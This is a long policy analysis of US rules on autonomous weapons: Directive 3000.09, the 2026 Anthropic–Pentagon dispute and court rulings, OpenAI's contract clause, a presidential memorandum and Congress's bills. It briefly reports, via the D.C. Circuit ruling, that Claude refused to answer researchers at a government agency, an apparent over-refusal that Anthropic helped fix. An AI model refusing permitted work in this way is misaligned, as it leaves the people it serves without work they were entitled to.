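Officials can reassure the public without inventing a rule. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the issue was whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". He called that "the standard that matters", and his description of it is nearly the directive's wording.

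### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In late June, Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Officials had approved the new version in April but had not announced or released it, though it was unclassified. The latest public edition dated from 2018. The report, which NDTV republished, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting that describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisions a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

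The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Officials would still have to apply the directive to a completely autonomous weapon, including senior review unless the weapon was exempt. The quoted passages also don't make clear which "actions" AI would initiate. Sending a surveillance drone for a second look at a building is a step in targeting, but it is very different from firing at the building. If "actions" includes firing, the chapter describes what people usually call a human on the loop, and the weapons would be operator-supervised autonomous weapons under the directive.

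The doctrine warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says AI-assisted decisions raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and require unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant" and said they came from a multi-year process, so the chapter was probably not a hurried response to the war.

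A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The statement about AI technologies describes practice, and the available evidence mostly supports it. Phalanx guns have selected targets since 1980, but they use conventional software, so they need not count as AI. Nobody has publicly identified a US weapon in service that uses AI to choose its targets and attack them without approval. The official may also have broadened an assurance about one product. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, which carries an earlier version of the Bloomberg story, reports that on 25 June the Pentagon announced new AI tools for commanders and said that this system would not select or strike targets by itself. The Pentagon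 had not yet responded to Bloomberg in that version, and its later reply applied the same assurance to all the department's AI.

The official did not cite a rule requiring that a human "always" be in the loop, and the directive does not contain one. The official also did not define "critical operational decisions". If the phrase means decisions to begin an attack or send a weapon on a mission, the statement is consistent with the directive and would still be true of Horowitz's bomber-hunting aircraft. If it means every decision to strike, the statement goes beyond what the directive requires, and the military could not keep the promise if it adopted the completely autonomous systems that it anticipates in its own doctrine.

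Other officials were already describing weapons that would leave very little time for human approval. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate panel about a planned space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within about 90 seconds of launch. Murray had questioned the need for a human in the loop in this kind of case, where a weapon destroys a missile before it can strike. Michael also wanted autonomous systems to look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

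Senator Mark Kelly wanted more than assurances, so earlier in June he added a provision to the annual defence bill that was meant to ensure humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). His amendment does not prove that no rule existed, since Congress can put an existing policy into law to stop officials from changing it. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is also closer to Horowitz's preferred language than to Milley's, because a commander could bear ultimate responsibility for a strike on a target that no person had selected.

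## The directive in the Pentagon's 2026 disputes and contracts with AI companies

Between autumn 2025 and early March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, negotiated with the Pentagon over contract terms on autonomous weapons. Anthropic insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons, lost its Pentagon work and went to court. OpenAI agreed to a limit that applies only where law or policy requires human control, so how much it forbids depends on what Directive 3000.09 requires.

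### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits or see how the Pentagon used the model.

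In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

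Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

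Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The word "entirely" seems to make this narrower than the directive's category, which includes weapons that an operator supervises. The imaginary drone in its third setting, with the radio off, is fully autonomous under both definitions. In its second setting, where an operator can call off an attack, it is autonomous under the directive but perhaps not fully autonomous under Amodei's definition. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" is vaguer still, and the court's account of the facts does not define it.

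His reason is close to one already in the directive, since a weapon that relied on an unreliable model should fail its tests. The two sides therefore disagreed less about whether unreliable AI should control weapons than about who decides when it is reliable enough. The directive leaves that decision to Pentagon officials, but Anthropic wanted to make it for its own product.

### The Pentagon's case

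Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. In early December he asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view say instead that the company made an offer on missile defence.

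If Michael's side is right, the arrangement would have been unworkable, because nobody can negotiate an exception while a missile is in the air. The directive handles this better because officials classify and approve weapons before anyone needs them, and supervised systems that defend bases against missiles do not need senior review. But the need to shoot down missiles is weak support for removing a limit that also covered attacks on people.

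Michael's other practical worry was depending on Claude, which had until recently been the only AI model cleared for classified settings. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. The Republic reports that he said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" for autonomy because China and other rivals could give the same independence to swarms of drones and underwater vehicles. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports him saying that the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

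The Pentagon's chief technology officer also objected on democratic grounds, saying in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* that the Pentagon would not let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* likewise argues that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

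This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a military that had to satisfy each supplier's own ethical conditions would be hard to run. Michael's appeal to Congress is weaker because the main rules on autonomous weapons were in the department's own directive. Anthropic was therefore mostly asking for more than the Pentagon required of itself. Amodei also accepted that the department could choose its contractors, and he offered to help it move to another one. The accountability argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to take that offer, but it does not by itself justify punishing the company.

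### The offer to acknowledge existing policy

Shortly before the talks collapsed, the Pentagon offered a compromise. It held that its internal policies already restricted fully autonomous weapons, so a contract did not need to, but Michael told CBS News that the department would put in writing that "we're specifically acknowledging these policies that have been in place for years". The directive is the main policy that fits this description. Anthropic replied that the offer was "paired with legalese" that would let the Pentagon ignore the guardrails, CBS News reported.

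The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. A contract that merely acknowledged it would have let the Pentagon use Claude in a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the required tests and review, so Anthropic had reason to reject Michael's offer even without the legalese. Someone who believes that the directive bans such weapons, or requires a person to approve each strike, would think that he had offered Anthropic nearly everything it wanted.

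Michael seems to have understood the difference. He said the Pentagon would "never" promise a company in writing that it would not be able to defend itself, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing", according to CBS News. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell gave a broader assurance that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the radio station WFMD reported. In the official US view, a commander who sends out a radar hunter is involved, so Parnell's statement would not rule out such a weapon.

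### The designation and the courts

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

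Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft with the comment "I think we are very close here".

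The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and they reached opposite results.

The California case concerned a procurement law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public and had no sound basis for thinking it would sabotage Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

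On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's action under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the company's motive. Anthropic could not change a model after delivering it, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

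Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This seems to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin discusses. By her account, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version Anthropic had made for national security work, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how Claude would behave in a weapon.

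The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin thought it had acted mainly because of the company's public criticism. Both explanations may be partly right. Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract term, but Anthropic's refusal does not explain why he told military suppliers to stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

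Neither ruling depended on what the directive requires, but the appeals court's ruling affects any company that wants to set its own limit. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She argued that Congress had meant "manipulate" to cover deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

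The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic therefore remains in force, although the California injunction still blocks the other designation. Contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.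 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic would not allow its software in "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. That complaint is broader than the dispute in the court record, where Anthropic insisted only on restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei had listed operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

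### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and published part of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract wording on the same page is narrower. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

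The next sentence cites the directive by number and date, but only for the duty to verify, validate and test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The blogger drew337494 pointed out in *Perfectly Transparent* that this is a testing requirement, not a prohibition. The requirement implies that the Pentagon may use AI in autonomous weapons, since otherwise there would be nothing to test.

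The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, so Pentagon policy does not require human control of every autonomous weapon, and the clause forbids much less than the red line would. The clause applies most clearly to a weapon that officials have approved only as semi-autonomous, because the operator must keep control over the selection of targets. If the Pentagon had approved only the imaginary drone's first setting, for example, OpenAI's model could not choose trucks for it, a use the directive already prohibits. The clause would probably also cover decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons, if the 2022 promise of a human in the loop is still policy. It would probably cover operations whose rules of engagement require a human to approve each strike too, if those rules count as "Department policy".

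Once senior officials have approved an autonomous weapon, the directive no longer gives the clause much effect. The table compares the two companies' limits for six uses. Its last column is based on the assumption that the directive's "human judgment" differs from "human control".

| What the model does | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests targets to an operator who approves each strike | Allows it | Allows it |
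| Chooses trucks for a drone approved only as semi-autonomous | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Chooses radars for an approved radar hunter | Probably forbids it | Allows it |
| Chooses incoming missiles for a supervised defensive gun | Unclear, and in dispute during the talks | Allows it |
| Chooses people as targets for an approved autonomous drone | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Chooses targets for a cyber tool | Unclear, because the terms allowed offensive cyber operations | Allows it unless another rule requires human control |

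OpenAI could argue that the assumption is wrong because requiring appropriate human judgment is a way of requiring human control. Pentagon policy would then require human control of every autonomous weapon, and the clause would forbid the model to direct any of them independently. The US government would have a strong reply, because it has told the UN talks that judgment and control are different. The Pentagon could also argue that a model is not acting "independently" when a commander has set the area, the time and the kind of target. A clause that repeated OpenAI's red line would have avoided both arguments.

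### Cloud-only deployment

Besides the clause, OpenAI relies on running the model in the cloud, keeping control of its safety software, and involving staff with security clearances. On its website, OpenAI answers "No" to the question of whether the Pentagon could use its models to power autonomous weapons, and says that fully autonomous weapons would require the model to run on the device itself.

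That is true of a drone with its radio off, but the directive classifies a weapon by who selects the targets, not where the software runs. A model in a distant data centre could choose trucks for the imaginary drone over a radio link while an operator watched, which would make the drone an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. An army that expects jamming might not want to rely on such a link, so the danger is smaller in practice, but the cloud requirement does not rule out such a weapon.

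OpenAI's safety software probably protects its red line better than the clause does. OpenAI can update the classifiers, programs that check how people use the model, and says they will let it verify that nobody crosses the line. Anthropic had nothing comparable. The undisputed evidence before Lin was that the monitoring in the government version of Claude could not intervene and that Anthropic could not see the results, although *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, says this version had classifiers that could refuse requests.

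The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that a supplier's power to shape how its model behaves can be a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI has more continuing power over its model than Anthropic had. The Pentagon agreed to that arrangement and shows no sign of objecting. But if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful strike, Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement could apply to OpenAI.

### If the policy changes

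OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Within days, Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld, a contract-law expert, examined that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026). They highlight the clause's opening permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which gives no date for the law. The published text gives a date only for the directive, in the sentence on testing. The phrase "Department policy" has no date, so the Pentagon could reasonably read it as whatever its policy is when it uses the model.

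Even if OpenAI is right that its contract keeps the directive's 2023 text in force, that text does not require a human to approve strikes. It requires testing and sets a standard of appropriate human judgment. If OpenAI is wrong, its limit will change whenever the directive does, which could happen soon because the June 2026 memorandum ordered an update. The update could also make the clause stricter if it required human control.

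On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. It announced no change to the clause on autonomous weapons.

### A limit of one's own

Anthropic's limit would not have changed with Pentagon policy, and most of what it ruled out was clear without reading a directive. But it left borderline cases undefined, the company could not enforce it, and it lasted only as long as the customer would accept it. OpenAI's clause was easier for the Pentagon to sign, probably because it requires little that the department did not already require of itself. OpenAI kept its role in the Pentagon's classified work and safeguards it could run itself. Whether OpenAI got the better deal depends on how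 much one trusts those safeguards, because the contract wording does not guarantee the red line.

OpenAI nevertheless told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had won. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

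Google, Nvidia and others have followed OpenAI in agreeing to the Pentagon's main demand, "any lawful use", according to an unattributed news summary on philosophy.cafe. Hegseth's January order applies to all the department's contracts for AI services, so any new contract with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would need the same term. A contract with that term can also include a separate clause on autonomous weapons, as OpenAI's does. Without such a clause, the contract sets no limit on autonomous weapons beyond the law, which does not require a human to approve each strike.

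## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. A little over three months earlier, OpenAI had agreed to a limit that depends on "Department policy", and the directive is the main policy covered by that phrase. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue the update, until 3 September. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year.

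Trump did not need a vote or a public consultation to order the rewrite. If Congress had banned autonomous weapons by statute, he could not have lifted the ban by memorandum, and the department would have had to persuade both chambers to change the law.

### The policy the update must fit

The order takes up one sentence of the memorandum. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit the policy in section 2. Trump did not name any clause for the Pentagon to change. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment" and mentions human oversight only in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

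Section 2 has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption and assurance are the most directly relevant to weapons. Under adoption, agencies must speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under assurance, they must test the AI they use, and it must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Adaptation is mostly about buying from many suppliers, and accountability is mostly about protecting Americans from censorship and unlawful surveillance.

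Officials could argue for shortening the senior review on the grounds that it is an unnecessary barrier, or for keeping it on the grounds that it is how the department makes sure a weapon is reliable and controllable. The order's opening paragraphs, which blame earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", favour shortening it.

The memorandum could lead to a stricter directive. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under a strict reading, this would rule out a radar-hunting weapon with no radio link, because nobody could correct it after launch. The 2023 text does not require such a link. A looser reading would let engineers meet the definition by fixing the software between missions, and this reading is more likely because the memorandum's stated aim is to speed things up.

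The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that the update could end up "radically changing the American approach to AI-enabled warfare" (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026)). The change could be big, but smaller than someone who mistook the directive for a ban might expect, because senior officials can already approve an autonomous weapon for any kind of target. The Pentagon can still loosen the process, including who must approve a weapon, which weapons are exempt and how much evidence the reviewers need. That matters a good deal, because few other checks involve officials outside the programme.

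The Pentagon wanted an update before Trump ordered one. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", The Cipher Brief reported. She asked Emil Michael whether the department had formally reviewed its rules. He did not say, but he told her the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. He also said policy should account for different levels of risk and be updated more often than in the past.

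Michael's examples were mine-hunting and a space-based missile interceptor. The interceptor might not fit the current exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles, since it would strike a missile soon after launch, far from whatever it was protecting. The Pentagon could solve that problem with a wider exemption for missile defence, without relaxing any rule on weapons that attack people.

### Ending contracts with companies

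Section 3(b) of Trump's order also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy in section 2, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. An agency may make an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

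The clause requires a repeated pattern of conduct, so it is narrower than Crowell & Moring's description of its targets as AI companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". A company that asked for a limit once, and dropped the request when the Pentagon refused, would not clearly meet that requirement. The description does fit the timing, since the clause came three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

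The assurance policy may cause suppliers more trouble. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI runs its own safety software, and a classifier that blocks a request prevents a use of the system. The government agreed to this arrangement, but it is unclear whether its approval allows a company to block use or only to modify the system. If approval covers only modification, the safeguard that best protects OpenAI's red line conflicts with federal policy.

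The clause also makes it riskier for a company to seek stricter contract terms if the directive is loosened. Suppose the Pentagon dropped senior review for drones that select vehicles as targets. A company that then repeatedly insisted on contracts requiring human approval for every strike might be engaging in the pattern of conduct that agencies must punish under the memorandum.

### Status in early December

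News and web searches on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text was still the latest known version.

The directive may have changed without a public report. The department published a news story by Garamone about the new text in January 2023, so it might announce this update too. But in April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine without public notice, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, due the same day as the update, which could contain instructions on weapons that the public will not see.

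The delay may be procedural. On the department's standard timetable, the steps after drafting take 160 working days, so even if a draft had been ready on 5 June, they would have lasted until the second half of January 2027. Officials can speed up priority work, but Trump had given them well under half the usual time. Nobody outside the government can force them to finish, because the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court.

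CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* says the order places the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. That overstates the change, since the department already had to check every directive each year. The order newly ties the review to progress in AI and to the president's own policy. A company that relies on the directive's wording may now have to reread it every year.

### What Congress has required

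Congress has passed several laws about the directive, all of them reporting requirements. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to the directive, and a 2025 defence act requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The newest rule covers waivers. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* added section 130g to title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. The secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The act also added legal reviews to the reports on approvals and deployments.

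If the deputy secretary waived the senior review for the radar hunter on 1 March, the committees would have to receive the notice by 31 March. US forces might have been using the weapon for weeks by then. Members could hold a hearing or try to cut the funding, and the notice would make both easier. But the waiver would not need their consent, and the law has no provision ending the waiver if the notice is late.

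The duty to report waivers covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it by issuing a new version. But a new version could reduce the number of cases the duty applies to. If it exempted radar-hunting weapons from senior review, they would not need a waiver, and there would be nothing to report. Congress would learn of the exemption under the separate rule on changes to the directive, but not of each weapon that used it.

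### The Senate's attempt to write the standard into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June. Its draft of the annual defence bill would turn the human-judgment standard and the senior review into law. Arms Control Today reports that the bill would also require that human operators can supervise the systems it covers, that someone can intervene or stop them, and that the systems have a fail-safe way to return to manual control. The systems would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

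Read strictly, the supervision rule would exclude the imaginary drone in its third setting, when its radio is off and nobody can stop it. Directive 3000.09 has no such rule, so this would be stricter. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and Arms Control Today concludes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The committee may have meant only that operators need a way to stop a weapon while they can still communicate with it. The bill would rely heavily on the department's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

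The draft's one flat prohibition would bar the use of AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike the directive, this provision forbids a specific act and lets no official approve an exception. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it prohibit a weapon or a use? |
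|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes to the directive | Law | No |
| Reports on approvals and deployments | Law | No |
| Notice of waivers | Law | No |
| Human-judgment standard and senior review | Senate committee draft | No, but the Pentagon could no longer drop them by itself |
| Operator supervision and a means to intervene | Senate committee draft | Possibly, for weapons that nobody can reach after launch |
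| No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Senate committee draft | Yes |

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Senator Mark Kelly's provision, which the committee adopted, would effectively override Trump's order by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A statute would prevail over the update wherever the two conflicted. But the directive's standard never required a person at every step, so putting that standard into law would not require one either. Any stricter rule would have to come from the clauses on supervision and intervention.

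The draft has not become law. *Defense Readout* (2026), a monthly briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its own version in July, but a Senate vote to open debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress does not enact a compromise before 3 January 2027, the bills expire and work starts again.

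The next attempt would have friendlier leadership in Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. He and Chris Coons introduced the bill on which most of the committee's autonomous weapons text is based. Trump could still veto what they pass. An official can change the directive with a signature, but Congress has tried for half a year to make it permanent and has not succeeded.

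### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Outside experts have mostly asked the Pentagon to update the definitions. Just Security opposes a wholesale overhaul but wants the directive to clarify the term "specific target group" and say where AI agents fit. It cites the company Scale AI, which uses "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves and suggest courses of action to commanders. It argues that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected machines than in any one weapon, which would make it harder to use rules that cover weapons one at a time.

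As a remedy, CSIS proposes applying the directive's test for an autonomous weapon to the software commanding a munition as well as to the munition itself. Either would count as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets by itself. Software can increasingly combine sensor feeds, assign targets to drones and decide when to strike, and CSIS expects it to do this soon without a person approving each step. The software would then make the decision to attack, and the drone would only carry it out.

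Ten copies of the truck-hunting drone, all in the first setting, would each attack only the truck they were told to attack. Each drone would look semi-autonomous on its own. But if software in a command post picked the ten trucks, with no person selecting them, the drones and the software together would behave like an autonomous weapon. The 2023 text arguably covers this already if officials treat the software as part of the weapon system, which the CSIS definition would require.

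That is a sensible change, although CSIS describes its effect too broadly. It says the new scope would take in any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include software that only suggests targets to a person, which does not meet CSIS's own definition. One example is the Maven targeting software, which CSIS says Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made a formal procurement programme in March 2026. If people approve every target Maven suggests, it fits the broader description but not the definition. CSIS also does not discuss the directive's exclusion of cyber tools, which can destroy things too.

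It also argues that without the change, targeting software would escape the assurance and accountability that the memorandum is meant to build. That is mostly wrong about assurance, because the memorandum's requirements for reliability, control and testing apply to "all AI technologies adopted", whether or not they count as weapons. The new definition would also subject the software to the human-judgment standard and the senior review.

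Reviewing such software would be difficult. Senior officials now approve a weapon for particular missions, targets and surroundings. CSIS wants command software that works with any drone any service buys, so each new drone could change what the software can attack. Officials might have to review it repeatedly, or approve it in terms so general that the review would mean little. The paper does not explain how to avoid this.

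CSIS does not oppose autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to own the command software, train with it from the start and begin experimenting now, on the grounds that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". It also says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy on board a weapon, which weakens the case for moving quickly. The argument about definitions does not depend on Russia, though, and people who want stricter rules could accept it as readily as people who want more drones.

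### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon is reorganising its forces without waiting for the update. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 30 September that Hegseth had announced a new command for the military's drone operations. On the same day he created Project Agincourt, a team that is due to have the command working by 1 October 2027. He named it after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger and more heavily armoured French army, and he expects cheap drones to beat expensive weapons in the same way.

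*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the team's leaders set their first deadlines. The leaders plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. If Congress does not legislate, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

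Sources disagree on how much the command needs from Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as with Space Command in 2019, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. National Law Review's account is more convincing because it identifies the statute and a precedent. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander.

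The Pentagon's budget request is a further sign of intent. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops and buys drones, had a budget of $225 million in 2026, and the department asked for roughly $54 billion for 2027, according to CSIS. Congress had not granted the request by mid-November, when the Pentagon was operating under a stopgap law that generally bars new programmes. The Army also aims to field "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year, National Law Review reports.

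These plans are strong evidence that the Pentagon wants large numbers of drones that need fewer people to run them, but weaker evidence about who will choose the targets. The command's approved mission refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", but an unmanned drone may be flown manually or may attack only what an operator has selected. The April targeting doctrine, which refers to "completely autonomous systems", is more direct evidence about who will choose the targets.

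The command would also not be exempt from Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 text, a drone that hunts trucks by itself would still need senior review unless the deputy secretary waived it. The Pentagon can change those terms before the command opens, as long as it tells Congress.

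## The claim that states already accept tool-only limits

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress, so the directive would be a fragile foundation for a wider argument about AI even if it were a ban. The misreading nevertheless invites such an argument. It is a general one that belongs to no particular author, and it has three premises:

1. US policy forbids machines to kill on their own, because the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve every strike.
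2. The United States is the leading military power, so if it accepts this limit, other states do too, or soon will.
3. Armed forces have stronger reasons than anyone else to let machines act alone, so states that accept the limit in war will accept it for AI in general.

If all three were true, governments would probably accept a tool-only limit in hospitals, banks and power stations, where national survival seldom depends on machines acting alone.

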